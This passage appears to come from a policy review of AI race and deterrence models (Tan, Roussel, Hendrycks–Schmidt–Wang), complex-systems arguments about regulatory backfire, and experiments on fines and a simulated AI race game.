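Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and the cost of war no longer cancels out when striking is compared with waiting. Here *π* is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. With the same numbers, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 35, or 60 if war is twice as destructive.

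Fear of disaster can even speed up the race in Tan's model. If a state believes that its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, then winning the race also reduces the danger it expects. This adds 10 to the advantage of leading when *D* is 100, and 20 when *D* is 200. Tan therefore expects that a serious but survivable AI accident wouldn't slow the race by itself, and might speed it up.

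These results depend on comparing leading only with following. If neither state deploys, both get 0. At a value of 30, a state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, since 0 is better than −4. With this option included, the suicide region is an assurance game. If each state has an even chance of being first when both rush, a state should wait when it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to wait. If the disaster is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A larger disaster therefore makes restraint easier whenever the rival might also hold back. Tan deliberately excludes the possibility that both wait by treating the rival's acceleration as a fact once the race is under way.

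*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post, similarly assumes that winning is valuable. It argues that a state should fear being dominated by a cheating rival more than being caught cheating, so no rational state would pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. A commenter replied that a cheating state might lose too if it built an AI that nobody could control. The author acknowledged the assumption about winning but still thought a pause would fail because nobody could verify it.

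Penalties work in Tan's model if they fall only on the state that deploys first. For example, an authority could require a deposit from that state and keep it if the AI had no independent safety certificate. An expected loss of 40 would raise the threshold for deploying from 10 to 60, the level the planner would choose. Tan admits that the full deposit would have to be twice the loss each state would suffer in a disaster. No state could afford that if the disaster were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

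Sharing the prize can also raise the threshold to 60, if the follower is guaranteed about 42 per cent of the value. Technology denial could therefore backfire, although Tan doesn't discuss this. If the follower could expect a quarter of the benefits, states would wait until the value reached 20 before deploying. Shutting the follower out completely would lower the threshold to 10, so both states would deploy sooner.

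### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues treat the rival's restraint as a choice, so the race in their model can end with both states pausing. The outcome depends on the cost of losing control of AI (*C*), the capability gap between the states, the advantage of winning and technological uncertainty.

A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A state that pauses is completely safe but slower. Racing improves its chance of winning, but carries the assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

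At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, two equal states that both pause each have a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If one state races alone, it wins 82 per cent of the time, but its overall risk of catastrophe is 12.3 per cent. Racing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6. Above that, each state will pause if it expects the other to.

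Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive. It cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway, and it cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent. A state will pause alone only if *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are therefore in an assurance game.

This comparison explains most of the disagreement with Tan. In Tan's model, waiting while the rival goes ahead doesn't reduce the risk at all, so no disaster is bad enough to justify waiting. In Roussel and colleagues' model, waiting reduces the risk a little, so a bad enough disaster justifies it. If both states can pause together, a much smaller disaster is enough to justify pausing.

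The stable outcomes also depend on the gap between the states. The table, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, lists these outcomes for the same winner-takes-all race. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Equal states | Leader has a 73% chance | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
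| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

If export controls widen the leader's advantage, they can make a pause either harder or easier to reach. At a cost of 2, equal states could agree to pause. If one of them has a 73 per cent chance of winning, they no longer can, because the weaker state has little to lose by racing. At a cost of 5, the same advantage makes the leader confident enough to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too.

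A moratorium is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller. If the loser still gets 0.3 instead of nothing, equal states can keep a joint pause when *C* is above 0.8. Roussel and colleagues report that this result agrees with an earlier model of technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024).

More technological uncertainty has a similar effect. If it doubles, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning to only 68 per cent, and a joint pause becomes possible at a cost of about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formula, so the variable measures how much the race depends on luck.

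They also expect a moratorium to be stable more often when states are unsure who is ahead. But the same uncertainty could make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could enter a conflict, each believing it would probably win.

The model's "moratorium" is also unusual because one of the states still wins safely in the end. A permanent ban would have no winner, so it would need different payoffs. Like the main version of Gan's model, this one assumes that the danger ends with the first arrival.

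They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and point to opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government fears a catastrophe enough to give up the prize. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

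### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

If neither fear of disaster nor trust holds a rival back, a state could threaten to wreck the rival's AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this strategy mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that controlled superintelligence alone could threaten every other state's survival, so its rivals would have good reason to stop it. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, at the extreme, bomb data centres. If every state expected this response, none would gain by bidding for dominance.

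In Tan's terms, the threat works like a penalty on whoever moves first, and no world authority is needed to enforce it. But the threat has to be effective and believable. Suppose a state's payoff is 3 from joint restraint, 4 from a successful bid and 1 if saboteurs ruin the bid. The threat deters the state only if sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

The saboteur must also be willing to act. Suppose it values submitting at 1, successful sabotage without a war at 2, and a war at −10. Even if the sabotage is certain to succeed, it is better than submitting only if the chance of war is below one in twelve. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research.

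Critics also object that nobody knows where the threshold lies. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a large training run might serve a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial product. A state that acts too early attacks a rival that wasn't making a bid, which can start a spiral, but if it waits for certainty it may be too late. The threat could also encourage states to hide or fortify their data centres, which rivals might take as evidence of a bid.

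To make the system more predictable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that a rival doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and using inspections to reduce suspicion. Announcing how they would escalate could help states keep a conflict limited once it began, but it wouldn't settle which project justifies the first attack. States would need a separate agreement on that, perhaps one that forbids letting AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

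Inspections could help enforce such a limit, but Tan expects their effect to change as the race nears its end. Early on, a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to make its AI safe. Near the finish, a follower that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the benefits, so that the follower has less to fear from coming second.

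## What complex-systems thinking adds

The models of races and threats take each player's payoffs as fixed and predict its behaviour from them. But a rule may also change what people want, what they believe and which companies stay in business. Researchers who treat an industry as a complex adaptive system concentrate on these changes. Such a system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to interventions.

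People often cite complexity as a reason not to regulate. If nobody can predict how the AI industry or a rival government will react to a rule, the rule may do more harm than good. Some researchers start from the same premise but conclude that governments should act sooner.

### Why results differ from intentions

Jervis (1997), in *System Effects*, argues that unintended consequences are unavoidable and unpredictable because people and states are so interconnected. He defines a system as a group of things in which changes in some produce changes in others, and the whole behaves differently from its parts. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, sums up the book as "we can never do merely one thing".

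Jervis begins with oil tankers. A second hull should reduce spills, but the result depends on what else changes. An owner who has paid for a stronger ship might spend less on other precautions, or a captain might take more risks. PWSRCAC's *Review of Double Hull Tanker Oil Spill Prevention Considerations*, from a citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Alaska, describes double hulls as key to preventing spills. It also warns that crews face new difficulties as tankers rely more on automation, which may make accidents more likely. So the second hull may prevent fewer spills than its designers expect, but this doesn't mean that it causes more spills than it prevents.

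Predictions are harder still when the people affected react to each other. *System effects and the problem of prediction* points out that people respond to what they believe others are doing, and that their beliefs may be wrong. An American official can't predict how China will misread a new rule if the mistake rests on information the official doesn't have. A review of *System Effects* gives the example of a treaty between two countries, whose effect nobody can judge without knowing how it affects other countries. An agreement between the US and China to pause AI development would raise the same problem if their researchers could move elsewhere.

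### Policy resistance

Feedback occurs when a change in one part of a system comes back to affect that part. Reinforcing feedback enlarges the original change, and balancing feedback shrinks it. Policy resistance is the tendency of a system's feedback to weaken or defeat an intervention.

*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) uses system dynamics, the study of feedback through computer models, to examine a declining American city. In the model, the city builds cheap housing to help its poorest residents. Poor people from elsewhere move in until jobs are so scarce that the city is no more attractive than other places. The new buildings also occupy land that employers could have used. As the area becomes poorer, pressure grows for more cheap housing, and the city builds it.

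In this model, migration cancels the city's overall improvement but doesn't make the city worse than before, because people stop coming once it is no better than anywhere else. Better housing must therefore be offset by something worse, which in the model is a lower chance of finding a job. The programme backfires if it was meant to make residents less poor, but not if it was meant to house more people.

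Balancing feedback can't turn a benefit into a loss if people react only to the benefit they actually receive. Suppose a seat-belt law would save 100 lives a year if everyone drove as before, but safer drivers take more risks and cause one extra death for every four lives the law saves on balance. The law then saves 80 lives a year, because there are 20 extra deaths. If there were one extra death for every life saved on balance, it would save 50. However strong the reaction, the law still saves some lives, because drivers who were no safer than before would have no reason to take more risks.

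A seat-belt law could backfire only if drivers overestimated how well a belt protects them, or endangered people it doesn't protect, such as pedestrians. A policy can also backfire if people react to the policy itself and not just to its results. A government might resent a chip embargo, for example, even if the embargo had little effect on its AI companies.

Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, quotes the essayist Lewis Thomas's warning that "Intervening is a way of causing trouble", but then asks how to find high-leverage policies, which produce lasting benefits. Forrester also believed that such policies exist, but that people who find the right place to intervene often make changes in the wrong direction. In the city model, he recommended demolishing some old housing and giving the land to employers.

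### Delays and thresholds

Delay can turn a sensible response into an excessive one. Suppose a regulator wants to cut AI accidents from 100 a month to 60. Each time it tightens its rules, the monthly total falls by 10, but only six months later. Four changes would therefore be enough. If the regulator tightens the rules every month until it sees the total reach 60, it will have made nine changes, and accidents will keep falling to 10 a month. Companies will then face more than twice as many restrictions as the regulator needed to meet its target. If the regulator instead repealed each rule after three months because accidents had not yet fallen, it would discard rules that would have worked.

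Forrester thought that policies which help in the short run usually do harm in the long run. He based this on the behavior of computer models, which he built from assumptions about how people make decisions rather than from a count of how past policies had turned out.

Thresholds are points at which a small difference has a large effect, and some are set by law. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), the Argentine engineering researcher Hugo Roger Paz studies students at the National University of Tucumán, who lose full enrolment rights if they complete too few courses. Losing this status made students more likely to drop out than their poor results alone could explain. The rule seems to have harmed the students who fell just short. Whether it raised the overall dropout rate also depends on how many students worked harder to stay above the line.

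Other thresholds are properties of the system itself. A race between two countries may settle down if hostility is at one level but escalate without limit if it is slightly higher.

### Richardson's arms race

In the 1930s the British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations, in which *x* is one country's effort and *y* is its rival's. In an AI race, effort might mean spending on more capable models.

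- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's effort is changing. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own effort holds it back. Richardson called *g* and *h* grievances, which push a country to do more whatever its rival is doing.

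Both efforts stop changing when the right sides equal zero, which gives:

- *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*)
- *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

If *k* and *l* are 1, *a* and *b* are 2, and *g* and *h* are 1, both countries settle at 1. At that level, each country's reaction to its rival adds 1, its grievance adds another 1, and its costs take away 2.

Now suppose the first country restricts its rival's access to chips. The rival's costs rise, so *b* goes from 2 to 3. But the restriction also gives the rival a new grievance, which raises *h*. The table gives the levels at which the two countries settle.

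| Effect of the restriction | Target's effort | Restricting country's effort |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction (*b* = 2, *h* = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost rises, grievance doesn't (*b* = 3, *h* = 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cost rises, grievance rises a little (*b* = 3, *h* = 1.5) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cost rises, grievance doubles (*b* = 3, *h* = 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost rises, grievance triples (*b* = 3, *h* = 3) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
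| Grievance doubles, cost doesn't rise (*b* = 2, *h* = 2) | 1.67 | 1.33 |

If the grievance doubles, it exactly offsets the higher cost and both countries continue as before. With a smaller increase, the restriction slows the race, and with a larger one, it backfires. The worst result in the table comes from a restriction that the target resents but can easily evade.

A backfire might not show at first. Losing chips might hinder the target at once, while the grievance takes years to build up. The target's effort would then fall towards 0.6 before climbing to 1.4, and an analyst who measured it in the first year would conclude that the policy had worked.

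A restriction might also make the target more sensitive to what its rival does, which would raise *l*. If *b* is 3 and the grievance stays at 1, the target's effort is back at 1 when *l* reaches 2, and it rises to 1.67 when *l* is 3 and to 7 when *l* is 5. When *l* reaches 6, the two countries' efforts never settle, because their reactions to each other fully cancel the restraining effect of costs and their grievances keep pushing both efforts up.

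In general, the race settles only if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Close to that limit, a small increase in sensitivity greatly increases the final level of effort, and the countries take longer to reach that level. When *l* is 5, the last part of the adjustment takes almost five times as long as in the original example, so early figures would be especially misleading.

Beyond the limit, the outcome can depend on where the countries start (path dependence). Suppose *k* and *l* are 2, *a* and *b* are 1, and the countries feel goodwill instead of grievance, so that *g* and *h* are −1. Both countries' efforts then grow without limit if they add up to more than 2, and shrink to nothing if they add up to less. A brief restriction that reduced the total from 2.1 to 1.9 could therefore end the race permanently, if it didn't destroy the goodwill, and a brief provocation could start one.

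The equations also apply to a government that restricts its own companies. In the original example, raising *a* from 2 to 3 lowers that country's effort to 0.6. Its rival's effort falls to 0.8, because the rival has less to react to. This result contradicts the warning that a rival would speed up, but only because Richardson assumed that each country responds to more effort with more effort. A rival that saw a slowdown as its chance to get ahead would have a negative *l* and would speed up. Gan's model of three AI labs produced both reactions, depending on the size of the prize.

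Above all, the equations leave out foresight. Each country reacts to what its rival is doing now, without considering how the rival will respond to its own next move. Richardson thought of the equations as a description of what people would do if they didn't stop to think. The equations also have no point at which one side wins, and they don't distinguish between careful and careless AI development.

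Grievance has no standard unit of measurement either. The example shows that a restriction can backfire if it angers its target enough, much as in the spiral model of how wars start. But a government can't use the example to predict whether a particular chip control will cause that much anger.

### Rules that change what they regulate

The countries in Richardson's model can respond to a restriction only by increasing or reducing the same activity, but companies can also change what they do. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk-based AI laws such as the EU AI Act treat risk as a fixed property of a system, even though companies redesign their systems to fit the legal categories.

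Paz illustrates this kind of adaptation with a law against discrimination. A regulator classifies AI systems that make hiring decisions as high-risk and requires bias audits, documentation and human oversight. A company responds by splitting its system into several parts. One model filters the applications, another recommends candidates, and a person makes the final choice. Each part falls below the legal threshold on its own, and auditors find nothing wrong with any of them. But the person sees only the candidates the filter lets through, so the company may still discriminate, and nobody is clearly responsible.

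In the same scenario, small companies leave the market because they can't afford to comply. This is another case of path dependence, because repealing the law wouldn't necessarily bring them back. By then the large companies might have most of the customers and data. Waiting has lasting effects too. If a government doesn't regulate hiring systems until employers everywhere depend on them, the systems will be much harder to change.

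The scenario is invented. Paz writes that it reflects a repeatedly observed pattern, but gives no data on how many companies split their systems or how many applicants suffer. The scenario also describes displacement more than backfire, because the discrimination is harder to see but might be no more common than before, and some companies might comply in earnest. Paz wants regulators to examine the whole hiring process, treat each rule as provisional, and measure both compliance and the rule's effects on people, which would be more demanding than the law in the example.

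*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* has better evidence, although it is about students. The longest chain of required courses in the Tucumán engineering programme had 14 courses and took at least seven semesters. A student who failed an early course fell behind in every course that depended on it, and might then lose the right to enrol in full, which delayed them further.

In Paz's simulations of reforms, better teaching and more lenient rules achieved little by themselves, but much more when the university also shortened the chains of courses. Some reforms that removed barriers for badly prepared students kept them at university longer without reducing the dropout rate. Relaxing a rule, like imposing one, can therefore have unintended effects.

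Paz argues that these lessons transfer because universities and the AI industry are both complex adaptive systems. That similarity is a weak basis for predicting how AI companies will behave. Students have few of the options that companies have, such as lobbying the government, moving to another country or changing a product. Chinese firms, for example, have adapted to American chip controls. The study better supports testing a rule in a simulation before imposing it.

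### The case for acting early

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that governments may have to regulate AI before they have good evidence of harm, because the evidence may arrive too late.

They give several reasons why harm could spread quickly. Many companies build products on the same few base models, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. Connected systems can also bring each other down, as when a power cut causes an internet outage that then causes more power cuts. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are also unreliable. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than a quarter of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models.

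Kolt and colleagues first recommend giving regulators the money and legal powers to act early and on a large scale. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for strong intervention may therefore weaken over time, even as the evidence improves.

The second is about the structure of rules. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to revise rules continually as new information arrives. They favor broad standards that leave room for judgment over detailed rules meant to cover every case. Laufer and colleagues' model of two firms supports regular revision, because a fixed minimum safety standard in the model could start to keep safety lower than it would otherwise be once customers were willing to pay more for safety.

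The third is about the level of risk at which a regulator should step in. Kolt and colleagues think a regulator should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They also criticise the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk partly by what is "reasonably foreseeable", because the worst failures of complex systems may not be reasonably foreseeable.

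The main complex-systems argument is that the harm from acting early often adds up steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply. Suppose a regulator suspects a fault in a widely used AI model. If the fault is real, it has done 1 unit of harm so far, and that harm will double every month until the regulator imposes a rule. The rule itself would do 10 units of harm. The regulator can impose it now or wait six months to find out for certain whether the fault is real.

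If it acts now, it loses 10 units to the rule, plus 1 to damage if the fault is real. If it waits, it loses nothing if the fault isn't real, but 74 units if it is, with 64 from the damage and 10 from the rule. Acting now loses less on average if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 14 per cent. If the damage grew by 1 unit a month instead of doubling, the chance would have to exceed about 63 per cent.

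This argument applies only to dangers that spread, and Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. They leave the choice of thresholds to future work. They also assume that the harm from a premature rule stays limited. If a rule pushed two countries over the limit in Richardson's equations, that harm would multiply too. An embargo against a nuclear-armed rival might push them over it, though a safety test for domestic companies is unlikely to.

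Another drawback of flexible rules is that companies may put off investing in compliance if they expect a standard to change, and a threat of punishment deters less if the regulator might reconsider. Governments can also drop a flexible rule altogether. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Kolt and colleagues list among the adaptable frameworks.

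### Does unpredictability favour restraint?

Unpredictability alone doesn't show that a system will react badly to a rule. Suppose a rule directly saves 10 lives, while its side effects could be anything from 15 extra deaths to 15 more lives saved, all equally likely. The rule has a one-in-six chance of backfiring, but on average it still saves 10 lives.

Greater uncertainty can even make a rule more attractive if the government can measure the result, keep the rule if it works and repeal it if it fails. But uncertainty makes a rule less attractive if the damage could outlast repeal. A government can end a trial of mandatory safety tests much more easily than it can undo a hostile rival's decision to build its own chip industry.

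An advocate of regulatory restraint needs a reason to think that unexpected effects are usually bad. One possible reason is that the existing system already works well. If an industry has adapted to its conditions over a long time, regulators who change it without understanding it are more likely to damage it than improve it, just as a random change to an engine is more likely to do harm than good. This might be a good argument for leaving an old and successful institution alone, but it is less convincing for frontier AI, where companies have had only a few years to adapt and competition rewards speed more reliably than safety.

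Forrester's work shows that complexity by itself implies little about how much governments should do. In his model of the world, a 75 per cent cut in the use of natural resources after 1970 allowed the economy to grow until pollution became so severe that the population fell to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. But the remedy was much more intervention. The model reached a stable and comfortable state if governments also reduced investment by 40 per cent, births and pollution by half, and food production by a fifth.

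The same model is a reason to distrust confident predictions of backfire. In its basic version, the quality of life fell so far by 2020 that the world's population stopped growing, but the actual population was still growing that year.

### Hirschman and the perverse effect

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) observed in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* that opponents of reform had been predicting backfires for two centuries. He called their argument the perversity thesis, which holds that a policy will move society in exactly the opposite direction to the one intended. Critics used it against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state.

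Critics of aid to the poor used much the same language about 150 years apart. In 1833, the novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton called England's Poor Laws "the arch-creator of distress". In 1984, the American writer Charles Murray wrote of welfare programmes, "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

Hirschman also describes the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing important, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger something valuable. All three arguments are common in debates about AI. Critics of chip controls argue that the controls will spur China on, that smugglers will get around them, or that American companies will lose the income that pays for research.

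Hirschman notes that one critic can't easily argue both that a policy will backfire and that it will have no effect, so different critics usually make the two arguments. Richardson's equations show one way to combine them. A restriction can anger the target without raising its costs, and the target then does more than it would have with no restriction.

The main objection to the perversity thesis is that it claims too much. The discovery that actions have unintended consequences made social thought more uncertain, yet the thesis predicts with certainty that a policy will produce the exact opposite of its goal. Hirschman makes this objection to Forrester's article, which he compares to a religious writer's belief that a vengeful Providence frustrates human plans.

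Backfire is also only one of many possible outcomes. Some side effects are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. According to Hirschman, the most typical result is an offset, in which side effects cancel part of the intended benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to increase the total number of fatal accidents.

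Hirschman had checked one claim of this kind. A Colombian law of 1936 was meant to turn tenant farmers into owners, but according to most local accounts, it led landlords to evict their tenants. After studying the records, Hirschman concluded that the law had been quite useful and that its bad reputation was undeserved.

Acting on a prediction of backfire can itself do harm. Critics of the English Poor Laws had argued that relief encouraged idleness. In 1834, Parliament passed a new law that limited relief to workhouses and deliberately made them degrading. The law led to riots, broke up families and discredited the critics' argument for decades.

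But a claim can be true even if people have often made it for bad reasons. Hirschman accepts that perverse effects occur, and the rule at Tucumán seems to have harmed the students who fell below its threshold. *The rhetoric of reaction redux (2022)* adds that both left and right use these arguments, so their political origin is a poor guide to whether they are true. Hirschman argues from examples and general reasoning that backfires are rare, but he doesn't count how many policies backfire.

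One of those reasons applies only partly to AI. Hirschman expects governments to notice perverse effects and correct them, because they make policy in small, repeated steps. That fits a safety standard that a regulator reviews every year, but not a single confrontation over superintelligence, because governments might not get a second attempt.

### Comparing the two kinds of model

Game theorists derive choices from incentives, so if a regulator doubles a fine, they can recalculate what each player will do. Richardson and Forrester started from fixed rules of behaviour and traced the results over time. Their method shows how long a reaction takes and whether it dies out or grows. But if a policy gives people a reason to behave differently, the old rules no longer apply, and the modeller has to guess the new ones.

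Inspections illustrate the difference. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it knows its rival would soon discover any cheating and respond. This works even if neither firm ever cheats. In Richardson's model, countries respond only to what has already happened, so a threat that nobody carries out has no effect on them. Inspections would matter there only if the modeller assumed that they made the countries less reactive.

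Game-theoretic models have the opposite weakness. They usually keep the players, options and payoffs fixed, so they miss a grievance that grows for years after an embargo begins. Many also identify an equilibrium without explaining how the players would reach it. Evolutionary models such as Han and colleagues' partly explain this by having AI developers gradually copy whoever earns more, but the developers in these models don't look ahead.

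Some models combine game theory with complex-systems methods. In Gan's model of an agreement to pause, two countries weigh cheating against cooperation while their stocks of chips grow. Because the stocks grow, the agreement can work at first and fail later, whereas with fixed stocks it would either last or fail from the start.

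## Experiments on races, fines and punishment

Every model of an AI race contains assumptions about how people respond to rivals and penalties. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by paying people to play a simplified race, or by fining some groups and not others.

### An AI race for a two-pound prize

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported the results of an online game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed. Han also helped develop the evolutionary models of AI races, and the Future of Life Institute paid for some of the work.

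Players raced in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

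Unsafe choices carried a private risk, because the winner could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. With a maximum of 90 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of a setback.

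Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before they collected data. They expected players to be safer when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The results from 338 people supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90.

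The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that players weren't behaving as their model had predicted. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. (A caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the table of averages is clear.) The difference is barely statistically significant, and it disappears when the analysis controls for players' nationality and other characteristics. The three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

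The scoring may explain why a higher maximum had so little effect. The table gives a player's average points against a rival who always chooses Safe, in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and it adds little risk even in the harshest version. So the risk discourages players from choosing Unsafe constantly, but hardly from choosing it occasionally. A fine proportional to the number of violations would have the same weakness if one violation could win a race.

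### How players reacted to their rivals

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made from the second round on. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient is about 0.6 in the fullest versions of the analysis, enough to raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 per cent. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, it is only 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

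The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one specification (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

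Players who fell behind had a reason to choose Unsafe even when they could no longer catch up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risk.

The experiment didn't test regulation. The private risk resembles a penalty because it can make unsafe behaviour less rewarding, but there was no inspector to evade or government to resent, and both players in a pair always faced the same maximum risk. Every player also had a rival, so the results can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. The results also can't show that one player's Unsafe choice caused the other's, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

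If the patterns are real, they give little support to the idea that restraint by one side provokes the other. A rule that bound one player would give the rival more Safe choices to copy. It would also put the rival ahead, and careful players were less likely to turn to Unsafe when they were ahead. The player held back by the rule would be the bigger concern, if it could still take risks that the rule didn't cover.

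### Day-care fines that doubled lateness

The best-known experiment in which a fine backfired took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

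| Centres | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness increased at all six centres that introduced the fine and changed little at the four that did not. Those four show roughly what would have happened without a fine, so the fine backfired in the strict sense, although ten centres is a small sample.

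Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents learned something from the fine. The contract didn't cover lateness, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine began, they had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen, and the 10-shekel fine was less than the price of an hour's babysitting. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. Another explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers before the fine, but felt they were buying a service once it began.

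A small fine for skipping a safety test could mislead an AI company in the same way, if the company had previously feared that the government would shut it down. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they suggest that a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

### Where fines worked

Fines appear to have reduced late pick-ups from after-school centres in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. Parents helped design the fine, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases.

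Deschamps and Pénin attribute the success to these differences from Haifa. But the town introduced them all at once and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which ones mattered or how much lateness would have fallen anyway. People asked in an online survey to imagine being a Haifa parent also tend to say that a fine would make them more punctual, but this is even weaker evidence.

Traffic fines have deterred people more reliably. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught increased. Gneezy and Rustichini put the Israeli fine for running a red light at 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the day-care fine. Drivers also already knew that running a red light was illegal, so a higher fine gave them no reason to think the consequences would be mild.

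Fines can also affect different people in opposite ways. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Those who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the extra work. But people who generally cared about others performed worse when a fine applied, and more selfish people performed better. By the same logic, a modest fine might make a careless AI company more careful and a conscientious one less so.

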